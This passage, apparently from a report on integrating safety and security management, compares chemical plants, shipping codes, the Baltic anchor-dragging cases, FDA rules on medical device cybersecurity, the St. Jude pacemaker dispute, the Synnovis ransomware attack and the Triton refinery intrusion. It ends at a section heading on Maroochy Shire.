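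Both studies found some joint work. Several sites recorded safety and security incidents in the same system or held common emergency exercises, and IT experts took part in some discussions of process safety. But a separate IT unit usually handled cybersecurity, and in multinational companies that unit could be at a headquarters abroad. Staff often analysed security threats and process hazards separately. The researchers concluded that integrated management was "still in its infancy". Interviewees described cooperation with IT as good, but the researchers questioned whether it was enough for people to understand how an attack could become an accident.

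All but one of the companies were multinationals, so one can conclude little from the interviews about small local firms, which may have no separate IT unit to coordinate with. The researchers also sent out a survey but received only seven valid replies, three of them from one organisation. They suspect that secrecy about the subject kept the response low. All seven respondents had great confidence in their organisation's cybersecurity, and none reported any harm from a breach, but the researchers treat these answers as indicative at most. One interviewee, however, described an exercise in which organisers sent a fake malicious email to the city, emergency services, regulators and companies, and all of them opened it.

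The project also collected records of 369 deliberate incidents worldwide, in chemicals, energy, transport and related industries, from public sources. At chemical and petrochemical facilities, cyberattacks that infected the control network had caused five shutdowns but no major accident. The 2022 article reports serious consequences in pipeline transport, and companies have reasons not to disclose attacks. Still, the case for integrating safety and security at chemical sites rests more on what attackers could do than on accidents they have caused there.

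### One function or two

The main argument for merging safety and security into one function is that someone has to settle disputes between them. StJohn-Green writes that in many organisations the two have no common management below the company board, and by the time a dispute gets there it is far too late to settle details of design. Suppose the security team wants to install a patch tonight and the safety team wants three weeks to test it. If each reports to a different director, whoever controls the computer may end up doing as they like. A merged function would have one manager responsible for both the attack that might follow a delay and the accident that might follow a hasty patch. It could also save money on audits and shared equipment such as cameras, and would be less likely to miss a hazard that neither department would cover on its own.

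There are also good reasons to keep the two functions separate. Ylönen and colleagues observe that top IT experts are laypeople in process safety and that process engineers are laypeople in cybersecurity, so a merged department would still need both kinds of specialist, and its head would probably come from one side. Security staff also depend on outside contacts, such as the police and intelligence agencies, that safety staff rarely need. Two independent teams can each object openly when the other's plan looks dangerous, whereas a single manager can settle the dispute privately in favour of the side they understand better.

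Safety and security engineers may find it harder to combine their working habits than their knowledge. Safety work relies on open discussion and trust between colleagues, while security work restricts information and continuously checks whether people are trustworthy. The 2021 report by Ylönen and colleagues notes that employees can take such checks as a sign of distrust, as research in aviation has found. If the person who collects reports of honest mistakes also looks for saboteurs, staff may report less.

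Ylönen and colleagues recommend that the IT and safety departments stay separate but coordinate through permanent forums where their experts meet. They would also train IT staff to understand how an intrusion could upset a process, and process engineers to suspect interference when a device fails. StJohn-Green and Wetherill similarly want security experts to join the meetings where engineers look for hazards, and safety experts to help design network defences.

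For most large sites, coordinating separate safety and security teams seems better than merging them, provided that someone has the power to decide, since a forum can discuss a patch for weeks. A company could name one manager, well below the board, to rule on conflicts, and agree beforehand how long a safety check may delay a patch and what protection the plant must use in the meantime. A small site may have to give both jobs to one person. The evidence is limited, because neither publication compared accidents or successful attacks at sites with merged and separate functions. Such events are so rare that a comparison would need a great many sites.

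Putting safety and security events in one database helps analysts notice, for example, that a run of odd sensor faults began after an intrusion, but it also lets security investigators read what people wrote about their own mistakes. To limit that access, a site could use a single form that goes first to the safety team, which would pass on only the reports that suggest intent. But the safety team would then have to judge intent from a first report, often before anyone knows what happened.

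## How does shipping handle accidents and attacks?

Most large ships on international voyages follow separate codes for safety management and security, each with its own officers, documents and certificates. But the same small crew has to operate both systems, often before anyone knows whether an event is an accident or an attack.

### Two codes on one ship

The safety code grew out of a ferry disaster. On 6 March 1987, the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. Lord Justice Sheen, who led the British inquiry, also blamed the company's management for "the disease of sloppiness", a phrase that IMO's *Safety management and safety culture* quotes. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers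 ashore had refused.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, issued management guidelines in 1989 and turned them into the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in 1993. The code became mandatory for certain types of ship in July 1998, according to IIMS's *What next as the International Safety Management Code turns 20?* Each company must name a "designated person" ashore with direct access to top management, so that a captain's warning does not stop with a middle manager. AFCAN, an association of French ship captains, says this idea appeared only after the *Herald* sank.

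IMO's member states adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security (ISPS) Code in December 2002, in response to the attacks of September 2001. It covers port terminals as well as ships.

| | ISM Code (safety) | ISPS Code (security) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory from | 1998, for the first types of ship | 2004 |
| Responsible people | Captain on board; designated person ashore | Ship security officer on board; company security officer ashore; a security officer at each port facility |
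| Main documents | Safety management manual | Security assessment and security plan |
| Who may read them | Crew, wherever they need them for their work; auditors and inspectors | Only people with authorised access |
| Where reports go | To the company, for investigation and analysis | From the ship security officer to the company security officer |
| Certificates | One for the company and one for each ship | One for each ship |

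The two codes lead to different responses in an emergency. If a ship catches fire, the captain sounds the general alarm and calls nearby vessels for help. If hijackers board it, the crew can press a hidden button that alerts an authority ashore without sounding an alarm on the ship or notifying other vessels. This alert is silent because hijackers, unlike a fire, might react to an alarm.

The ISPS Code also restricts information sharing, because sharing can do harm as well as good. Inspectors in a foreign port can look through a ship's safety manual, but they may not normally read its security plan. If they have clear grounds to think the ship is breaking the rules, they can see parts of the plan, but only with the consent of the captain or the flag state (the country where the ship is registered). This keeps the plan from attackers, but it also means fewer outsiders can notice flaws in it.

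The codes do not forbid a company to give one person both the safety and security posts ashore, and a small company may have little choice but to do so.

### Where IMO put cyber risk

In June 2017, IMO chose to address cyber risks through the safety system, although an attack on a ship's computers is a security matter by most definitions and the ISPS Code's guidance for security assessors already covered computer systems and networks. Resolution MSC.428(98) encourages governments to make sure that companies deal with cyber risks in their safety management systems by the first annual check of each company's certificate after 1 January 2021.

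According to UK P&I Club's *IMO Resolution on Maritime Cyber Risk Management*, IMO reasoned partly that technology and threats change too quickly to rely on technical standards alone, so companies need a process for managing the risk. Gisela Vieira, then acting head of maritime security at IMO, gave a simpler reason in ABB's *IMO outlook*: an attack could compromise the ship's safety, particularly its navigation equipment, so preventing one "enhances safety".

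The choice meant that IMO needed no new treaty or certificate, because the ISM Code already required companies to assess all identified risks and auditors already checked that they did. The safety system also suits computer failures that nobody intended. If the electronic charts go blank, the crew needs the same backup and radar skills whether the cause is an attack or a faulty update. A sailor who has plugged an infected phone into a bridge computer can also report the mistake to the safety staff, which is probably easier than explaining it to a security officer.

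Putting cyber risk under the ISM Code also had drawbacks. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Maritime cyber risk management incorporated into the ISM Code* interprets the resolution to mean that companies should handle cyber risk as they handle the other dangers a ship faces. This is sound advice about taking the risk seriously, but poor advice if it leads a company to rank attacks by how often they have happened before. More people read safety documents than security plans, so it is riskier to list unpatched equipment in the safety documents. The ISM Code does not cover port terminals, so an attack on a terminal's cranes falls outside the resolution. The company security officer is more likely than the safety staff to have contacts in the police and navies, but may hear about a suspicious fault only if the safety staff pass it on.

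IMO has kept to this approach. In its 2017 guidelines, it asked companies to identify, protect, detect, respond and recover, across both office computers and the systems that run the ship. IACS, the association of classification societies, which inspect and certify ships, suggested changes to the guidelines in *Proposed improvements to MSC-FAL.1/Circ.3/Rev.2* (2024). The guidelines are now in their third revision. IMO's *Maritime cyber risk* describes them as high-level recommendations that complement existing safety and security practices, so companies still have to work out who does what.

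### The American rule

The United States put cyber risk under security law. The U.S. Coast Guard's final rule, *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (January 2025), is based on the Maritime Transportation Security Act, which Congress passed in 2002 while the ISPS Code was being developed. The rule applies to American-flagged ships, and to port and offshore facilities that need a security plan under that act. It does not apply to foreign ships visiting American ports.

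Since 16 July 2025, these organisations have had to report certain cyber incidents to the National Response Center, the federal office that also takes reports of oil spills. The U.S. Coast Guard required staff training by 12 January 2026. Owners and operators have until 16 July 2027, two years after the reporting duty began, to name a cybersecurity officer, assess their systems and submit a plan for approval.

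According to Louisiana Law Blog, organisations must tell the National Response Center about an incident "without delay" if they have not already reported it to the Coast Guard under an older port-security regulation, or are not subject to that regulation. The older regulation covers evidence of sabotage as well as cyber incidents, and reports made under it also go to the FBI.

An incident is reportable if it leads to, for example, a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in an important system, or serious disruption to the business. An incident still under investigation is also reportable if it "could reasonably lead to" such a result. This wording is useful when the cause is unclear. If a terminal's cranes stop and nobody knows whether an intruder or a bad update stopped them, the operator must report the incident without waiting to find out. But the report goes to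 a government body with links to law enforcement, so an employee who caused the failure by mistake may be less willing to explain it than under a purely internal safety system.

### A grounding in the Red Sea

On 10 May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Ships broadcast the position their satellite receivers calculate, and anyone can collect these broadcasts. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the *Antonia*'s broadcast positions showed large jumps, including one to a place about 80 km inland.

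Suspicion quickly fell on interference with satellite navigation, which can either drown out the real signals (*jamming*) or replace them with counterfeit ones (*spoofing*). Three days after the grounding, The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea is a Possible Victim* (2025) still treated the cause as a mystery, though it mentioned widespread disruption in the region. Two days later, Steve Bomgardner of Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company, concluded that interference had caused the grounding. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, calls it jamming but describes fake signals, which would make it spoofing. The distinction matters to a crew because a jammed receiver tends to lose its position altogether, while a spoofed one can keep showing a wrong position that looks normal.

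The tracking data are good evidence that false signals reached the ship, but weaker evidence that those signals caused the grounding. No officer would believe a chart that placed the ship 80 km inland, so the crew had some warning. A smaller, more plausible error may have misled them, or they may have noticed the problem and navigated badly without the satellite position. An investigator would need the ship's own recorder and the crew's account to find out. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* gives deliberate interference as the likely cause, but notes that the shipping company had not publicly confirmed it.

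The data also cannot show that anyone targeted the *Antonia*. Interference affects every receiver within range, so someone trying to disrupt drones or missiles could run a passing ship aground without knowing it was there. The grounding would then be an unintended result of deliberate interference.

The company could still learn from the event without knowing who sent the signals. Under the ISM Code, it would ask whether officers compared the satellite position with radar and depth readings, and could then change its training. A security officer would want to know where the interference came from and whether to avoid the area. Ships depend on one another's reports for this information, and the number of reports varies widely from week to week. In October 2025, MSCIO, a European naval centre that collects such reports, told captains not to trust the recent low numbers, since even one local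 loss of signal can be dangerous (MSCIO, 2025).

### Dragged anchors in the Baltic

On 25 December 2024, the *Eagle S*, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor for about 90 km along the bed of the Gulf of Finland and damaged five cables. *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025) gives the fullest account of the case against its officers. According to the indictment, the anchor damaged an electricity cable between Finland and Estonia at 12.26 pm. At 3.20 pm, the Finnish authorities asked the ship about its anchors, and two officers falsely answered that both were up and secured. The ship sailed on and damaged four telecommunications cables between 6.04 and 6.44 pm. The crew raised the chain a few minutes later, on the authorities' orders.

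Prosecutors argued that the officers had intentionally neglected their duties, but did not allege that they wanted to cut the cables or were following orders. The brake on the anchor winch was worn out, a pin had corroded until it snapped, and somebody had attached the securing cable to the wrong part of the winch. Prosecutors said the officers must have known that the anchor was likely to fall, and then ignored an obvious drop in speed. The officers replied that the chief engineer had blamed the lost speed on mechanical problems. They said they had answered the question about the anchors in good faith, because nobody had lowered one since departure.

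The court accepted that the anchor fell because its securing mechanism failed. In October 2025 it dismissed the case, because under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea only the flag state or a crew member's home country may prosecute over a collision or other "incident of navigation" outside territorial waters. It therefore did not decide whether the officers had behaved as the prosecutors alleged.

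The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed most of this decision on 27 August 2026 and sent the case back for trial. The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* explains that the judges were willing to treat the anchor's fall as an accident, which Finland could not have prosecuted, but held that sailing on after the false answer was not an accident. On this view, the voyage included an accident before the authorities' call at 3.20 pm and a possible crime after it. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court* describes a prosecution as unlikely because the three officers have left Finland.

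In a second case, the cargo ship *Fitburg* was sailing from St Petersburg to Israel on 31 December 2025 when it dragged its anchor chain and part of the anchor for about 130 km. It crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline, and damaged two of the cables. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the district court found on 5 November 2026 that the anchor's lock worked, the anchor was up when the ship left port, and the drag mark on the seabed reached back to the edge of Russian waters. The court concluded that somebody had lowered the anchor before the ship left Russian waters.

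The court did not establish who had lowered the anchor. Prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered it or that the bosun, who was responsible for keeping the anchor raised, had taken part. But the court held that both men must have known the anchor was down, and that the ship kept going for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact. It convicted them of aggravated sabotage and sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the bosun to two years and ten months. According to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026), both deny wrongdoing and the captain will appeal.

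Investigators could examine the locks and the seabed, but they learned much less about motives. The *Fitburg* judges found that the act was meant to cause society as much damage as possible. That is a strong conclusion, given that nobody has identified the person who lowered the anchor, and the appeal may test it. In August 2026, however, officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas told The Record that their governments were increasingly confident that the wider run of Baltic cable breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them.

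### What crews leave out

The ISM Code requires crews to report accidents and hazardous situations to the company. The code itself provides no protection for those who report, although separate IMO guidance recommends a just culture. *The effectiveness of the ISM Code* describes managers who often blame accidents on seafarers' negligence, which discourages reporting and so weakens a central part of the code. Crews also complain that its forms and checklists take time away from working safely.

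Lower-ranking sailors do most of the physical work in which near misses happen, but they usually do not report them, according to *Near-miss Reporting as Seen from Seafarers' Perspective*. Some do not know what counts as a near miss, and others fear blame and punishment or find the form too complicated. Some say minor near misses happen every day and reporting them all would take too long. No independent count of near misses exists to compare with the reports, so the scale of underreporting is harder to establish than the reasons for it.

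Many companies respond by requiring each ship to send in a minimum number of reports. *Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting* (Bhattacharya, 2019) examines this practice. A quota may help sailors who never get round to reporting problems. But a crew can meet it with reports of loose handrails and missing gloves while leaving out the mistake that might get somebody fired, and the company's figures will still look good.

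Fear of prosecution adds to the fear of losing a job. The owners of the electricity cable claimed about €105 million from the three *Eagle S* officers. Evidence in the case included the ship's voyage recorder, radio conversations, WhatsApp messages and extracts from the ship's safety management system. Officers who read about this have a reason to be careful about what they write down. If a junior officer reports a worn anchor brake in writing, the company could repair it. But if the company does nothing and the anchor falls, the report proves that the officer knew about the danger. It might also help the officer in court by proving that the company knew too.

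## What changed when medical device rules took account of hackers?

Medical device regulators, like IMO, dealt with attacks mainly by extending their existing safety rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also changed how it wants companies to rate the risk.

### From probability to exploitability

The main standard for managing risk in medical devices is ISO 14971, from the International Organization for Standardization. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A common severity scale has five levels: negligible (temporary discomfort), minor (an injury that heals without professional treatment), serious (an injury that needs professional treatment), critical (a permanent or life-threatening injury) and catastrophic (death). The company decides which combinations it will accept.

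Suppose 100,000 people wear an insulin pump that takes dose commands by radio from a handheld remote, without checking which remote sent them. A large enough dose could kill the wearer, so the severity is catastrophic. The manufacturer first considers accidents, such as another patient's remote triggering a dose. It estimates that these would cause one death a year for every 10 million pumps, or one per century among its own customers, and accepts the risk.

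The company then has to estimate how often somebody will do this on purpose. Nobody has done so in five years of sales, but that record is less reassuring than it would be for a part that might wear out, because the rate could change overnight once somebody publishes instructions. The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) calls such probabilities very difficult to estimate because they depend on factors such as the attack's complexity and whether ready-made tools exist. Companies without data traditionally use a reasonable worst case or set the probability to one. If the pump's maker sets it to one, every vulnerability that could kill someone is rated unacceptable, and the maker cannot tell which to fix first.

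The FDA still accepts these methods, but suggests rating *exploitability* instead, which is how easily somebody could use the vulnerability. It names the public Common Vulnerability Scoring System as one possible tool. In version 3.0, analysts multiply together four numbers for ease of attack, then multiply the result by 8.22 to get a score of up to 3.9. The table compares the pump's vulnerability with a similar one that an attacker can use only by plugging in a cable.

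| Question | Radio | Cable |
|---|---|---|
| How close must the attacker be? | Within radio range (0.62) | Touching the pump (0.20) |
| How complex is the attack? | Simple (0.77) | Simple (0.77) |
| Does the attacker need an account or password? | No (0.85) | No (0.85) |
| Does the wearer have to do anything? | No (0.85) | No (0.85) |
| Exploitability | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The company then considers exploitability and severity together to decide whether the risk of patient harm is *controlled* (acceptable) or *uncontrolled*. Both versions could kill, but the radio version is much easier to exploit, so the company would probably call it uncontrolled. It might tell wearers to switch off the radio and use the pump's buttons until a patch is ready. The cable version is harder to classify, though anyone holding the pump could already press its buttons. The FDA's examples include an unused communication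 port, which counts as controlled if the device blocks remote changes to its software and uncontrolled if it doesn't.

This method leaves threat out of the formula threat × vulnerability × consequence, so the company no longer has to guess how many people want to kill insulin users. But a score of 2.8 does not mean three times as many deaths as 0.9, and the score does not reflect motive. The scoring system's overall result, out of 10, also includes the effect on the device's data and operation, so a company that combines it with the severity of patient harm will partly count severity twice.

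The FDA's definition of an exploit covers accidental as well as intentional use of a vulnerability, so a company can act before anyone has established intent. Its definition of patient harm covers physical injury and death but not the theft of medical records. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* compares ten official documents from South Korea, the United States and the European Union and finds this limit in all three places. Because regulators handle cybersecurity mostly through ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, they tend to leave out risks that mainly affect data, services or the resilience of a whole system.

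### Fewer reports in return for quick fixes

American rules require companies to tell the FDA promptly when they correct or recall a device to reduce a risk to health. Patches for controlled risks do not count, so companies can usually issue them without a report. For uncontrolled risks, the 2016 guidance offers not to enforce the reporting rule if the company meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events linked to the vulnerability.
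- Within 30 days of learning about the vulnerability, it tells users, identifies interim protections and plans a fix.
- Within 60 days, it tests and distributes the fix.
- It actively participates in an information-sharing organisation that covers medical devices, and passes on what it told its customers.

In one of the FDA's examples, a company learns that strangers can reprogram its heart implant because of a password built into the software. It distributes a tested patch within 60 days, but must still report the flaw to the FDA because it has not joined an information-sharing organisation. If an attack may have contributed to a death or serious injury, the company has a separate duty to report it, whatever else it has done.

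This differs from non-punitive reporting in aviation, which protects employees who admit mistakes. The FDA excuses companies from some paperwork, and in exchange users and other manufacturers should hear about vulnerabilities sooner. The FDA itself may hear less, though makers of the highest-risk devices still have to list such fixes in their annual reports. One weakness is that the deadlines run from when a company learns of a vulnerability, so a company that doesn't look for vulnerabilities may never face them. Another is that a company may know of no injuries only because nobody has checked whether an injury involved an attack.

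### The law in 2026

The 2016 guidance is not binding, but Congress has since made some of its advice compulsory. The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023 added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company applying to sell one must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must also provide patches and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

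Blue Goat Cyber, a consultancy, says the FDA can put an application on hold if the required security information is missing. Avoiding a delayed launch probably matters more to most companies than being excused from filing a report.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains what the agency expects in these applications. The FDA issued it on 3 February to replace a version from June 2025. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) reports that the agency used a procedure meant for minor policy changes and technical clarifications. The revision was meant to match a new quality management regulation, in force since 2 February, that incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) noted in June that the recommendations remain non-binding,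 unlike section 524B. The 2016 guidance also remains available, with a note advising companies to check the new regulation.

### What the FDA's records missed

Companies and regulators can learn from attacks only if somebody records them as attacks. Kramer, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, tested whether the FDA's public databases recorded them this way. They read the agency's weekly reports from January 2009 to May 2011 and found 1,845 device recalls, of which 605 involved devices containing computers. They then searched a recall database going back to 2002 for the words "security" and "privacy". The first search found one recall, of a radiotherapy system that had failed to restrict access to its settings, and the second found none.

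The FDA's database of adverse events was no better. It had nearly 1,000 categories of product problem, but only three had names that suggested security or privacy. Those three received nine reports in almost 12 years. The four filed under "computer system security" concerned a powered wheelchair and three worn or loosened joint implants. Kramer and colleagues judged that only one of the nine was related to security or privacy. In that case, a monitoring system sent a heart patient's data to the wrong medical practice.

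The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, detected 142 malware infections affecting 207 devices at its 156 medical centres between 2009 and 2011. One infection, in a laboratory for heart procedures, forced staff to move patients to another hospital. All of the malware was of the kind that infects office computers, so whoever wrote it probably did not mean to harm patients. Some of it arrived on memory sticks that suppliers had brought to update the devices.

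The veterans' hospitals counted infections, while the FDA's database collected reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, so many of the 142 infections may not have been reportable. But Kramer and colleagues point out that doctors without security training are unlikely to tell a virus from an ordinary slowdown or crash. To test the reporting system, one of them submitted a report of a software vulnerability in a defibrillator. The report took nine months to appear in the database, whereas attackers can sometimes exploit a new vulnerability around the world within hours.

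Vidya Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, counted 18 FDA cybersecurity alerts between June 2013 and January 2025, 17 of them about high-severity vulnerabilities. The FDA had confirmed that it had no reports of injuries or deaths. This is only slightly reassuring if the reporting system still works as it did in 2012. Menon also describes a notable increase in alerts over time, but her list shows three a year in 2019, 2021 and 2022 and none in 2023 or 2024. *Regulatory Approaches* suggests that part of the older problem remains, because reports about device safety and information security still go to different institutions. Device regulators therefore see few of the vulnerabilities and near misses that security bodies hear about.

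### The St. Jude dispute

In 2016, the security research firm MedSec found vulnerabilities in pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. Researchers normally tell the manufacturer first, so that it can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the problem. MedSec instead licensed its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that had bet on St. Jude's share price falling, in return for payment linked to its profits. They announced the findings publicly on 25 August, and the shares fell by as much as 10%.

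Muddy Waters justified this in its report, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, by saying that neither firm was confident St. Jude would put patients before profits if approached privately. The report left out technical details that might help an attacker. St. Jude called the report "false and misleading", according to Fortune's *St. Jude Calls Report of Cyber Flaw in Heart Monitors* (2016), and later sued both firms.

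Outside experts disagreed about the evidence. Kevin Fu of the University of Michigan, who had worked on the 2012 database study, said his team had reproduced the reported error messages without any security problem. Fu called the report inconclusive but not false, as quoted in *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016). In October, Muddy Waters filed a report in court from another security firm, Bishop Fox, which had carried out test attacks from 10 feet away. Bishop Fox was helping the defence, so it was not neutral. The FDA meanwhile told patients to keep using the devices because the benefits far outweighed any security risk, according to a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News.

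In January 2017, the FDA confirmed vulnerabilities in St. Jude's home transmitter, which relays data from the implant to the doctor. St. Jude, by then owned by the larger device maker Abbott, issued a patch the same day. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the US authorities knew of no actual attacks.

An FDA inspection the next month partly supported MedSec's distrust. The agency's warning letter, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017), says that St. Jude commissioned an outside security assessment in 2014 but did not accurately incorporate the findings into its own risk ratings. As a result, St. Jude rated the risks as acceptable, although the assessors had found several that were not adequately controlled. One was a universal code, built into the defibrillators, that unlocked communication in an emergency. St. Jude had listed the code as a safety measure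 but never assessed it as a hazard.

The same letter describes a similar failure involving an accidental fault. Internal short circuits were draining some defibrillator batteries early. St. Jude repeatedly recorded the cause as undetermined, even when its supplier had found evidence of a short circuit, and left those cases out of its risk estimates. In November 2014, it told managers and medical advisers that the short circuits had directly caused no deaths or serious injuries, although it had already examined a device from a patient whose death the FDA links to the problem. The company also underestimated a physical fault it could examine in its own laboratory, so the difficulty of predicting attackers does not fully explain the low security ratings.

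The FDA also criticised how St. Jude produced the transmitter patch. The company released it about a month before approving the matter under its corrective action procedure, and without confirming that it had completed the tests to show that the patch worked and did not harm the device. Industrial plants face the same conflict over patches, but in this case public pressure may have pushed the company to act quickly.

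None of this proves that St. Jude would have ignored MedSec. Going public first had a downside for patients, who heard about the danger more than four months before the transmitter patch and a year before a fix for the pacemakers themselves. MedSec and Muddy Waters also stood to gain from making the danger sound as bad as possible.

### The patient's choice

The pacemaker fix came in August 2017 and involved about 465,000 devices (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*). Nobody had to have a pacemaker removed, but each patient had to visit a clinic for an update to the firmware, the software built into the device. The update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute.

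The update also had risks. Sophos, a security company, quotes failure rates from earlier updates: 0.161% of devices went back to their old firmware because the installation was incomplete, and 0.023% lost their settings. At these rates, updating all 465,000 patients' pacemakers would result in about 750 incomplete installations and 107 pacemakers with lost settings. Abbott also warned that a device could stop working completely.

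Patients had no comparable figure for the risk of an attack. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, rated the most serious vulnerability 7.5 out of 10 and said that an attacker would need to be nearby and highly skilled. This score helps a manufacturer decide what to fix first, but a patient cannot compare it with a 0.023% chance of losing the pacemaker's settings. To choose sensibly, the patient needs at least a rough estimate of how likely an attack is, and the exploitability method was meant to avoid making that estimate.

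The choice was hardest for people whose hearts depend on the pacemaker for every beat, because both an attack and a failed update could be more dangerous for them. Abbott's advisers recommended that doctors consider updating these patients' pacemakers where temporary pacing and a replacement device were available. For everyone else, they suggested discussing the update at the next routine visit. Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* points out that most doctors had less experience with security risks than with medical ones.

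*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients got the pacemaker update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. A patient who relies on the pacemaker for every heartbeat and knows of no one who would want to harm them could reasonably decide to wait, so the other 75% were not necessarily careless.

### A death after a ransomware attack

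On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and clinics in London, with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays to unlock them. Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* reports that two hospital groups postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) says Synnovis did not fully restore its services until December 2024.

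A patient at King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust, one of the two groups, died unexpectedly during the disruption. The trust carried out a patient-safety investigation, its standard practice after such a death, and shared the findings with the patient's family. The investigators found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack, according to a trust statement quoted in TechRadar's *Ransomware disruptions contributed to a patient death, NHS finds*.

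The investigators could reach this conclusion without knowing who the attackers were or what they wanted. They reviewed the patient's care, much as they might have if a flood had closed the laboratory. But the trust did not publicly name the other factors or say how much the delay mattered, so its statement does not show that the patient would have lived if the result had come on time.

Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes an attack that disabled a laboratory hospitals relied on. It was the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had contributed to a death. Doctors had also linked the attack to two cases of major harm, 11 of moderate harm and 120 of minor harm. The attackers, a group called Qilin, had demanded $50 million and refused to accept responsibility for the harm. They may not have wanted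 anyone to die, but the risk to patients was obvious.

Such figures are rare. After an attack on Ireland's hospitals in 2021, health executives said they had no numbers on specific harms, although hospitals had postponed treatment for scores of patients with cancer and other serious conditions. A mother sued an Alabama hospital, alleging that her baby died because a ransomware attack in 2019 kept doctors from seeing the fetal monitoring results. The hospital settled. The trust at King's found the link because it routinely reviews unexpected deaths, whether or not anyone suspects a crime.

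## How do investigators tell an attack from an accident?

The hospital trust that investigated the London patient's death knew about the ransomware from the start. But the first sign of an attack is often a machine that stops for no obvious reason, and an accidental fault can look exactly the same, so investigators can mistake one for the other.

### The refinery that shut down twice

On a weekend evening in early June 2017, a controller in the safety instrumented system halted operations at Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Schneider Electric, which made the controller, examined the equipment. The plant restarted after seven days, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), and staff attributed the shutdown to a mechanical problem.

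Intruders had caused the shutdown by mistake. According to a later US indictment, summarised by Dark Reading, they found a controller set to accept new programs and installed an early version of Triton, malware written for that type of equipment. The safety system detected the bad code and started an emergency shutdown within minutes. It had worked properly, so an engineer looking for a broken part would not have found one.

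Accounts differ on what happened next. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the second shutdown, says in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) that Schneider collected the controller's logs, checked its mechanics and fixed what it thought was a mechanical fault. Schneider replied that its staff were not on site, that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that disconnecting the power had erased their memory. The laboratory could only test whether the hardware worked. It found no fault and sent the hardware back. E&E News, which interviewed people involved, reports that Schneider's specialists did run tests at the plant but found nothing very unusual.

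On either account, the June investigation did not include a cybersecurity analysis, as Gutmanis says in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). If Schneider is right, the plant also destroyed some of the best evidence by unplugging the processors. The laboratory's finding of "no fault" was a reason to keep investigating, because it made an ordinary equipment failure less likely.

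The intruders stayed for another two months and ran their programs several more times. On 4 August, six controllers shut down. This time the plant called in a team from its part-owner, Saudi Aramco. The team, which included Gutmanis, interviewed employees and at first could not rule out a malicious insider. It then found the attack tools on an engineer's workstation and traced the intruders' route through a badly configured firewall between the office and control networks.

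People investigating an attack may face deliberate interference that engineers investigating a worn valve do not. Here, the intruders noticed the investigation and deleted files. When the plant introduced login codes sent by text message, the intruders changed the phone numbers in its contact lists so that they would receive the codes.

Idaho National Laboratory reports that the second outage lasted ten days and led to about $938,000 in lost revenue. It describes a complete shutdown, but that figure seems low for one, because E&E News puts the company's annual sales at more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day. E&E News says that only part of the complex stopped, which may explain some of the gap. The danger was more serious than the lost revenue, because the affected controllers protected equipment that could have released toxic hydrogen sulphide.

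The intruders probably did not intend the August shutdown either. Both shutdowns seem to have been accidental results of a deliberate intrusion, so, as in the *Eagle S* case, asking whether they were accidents or attacks may have been too simple.

### Sabotage at Maroochy Shire

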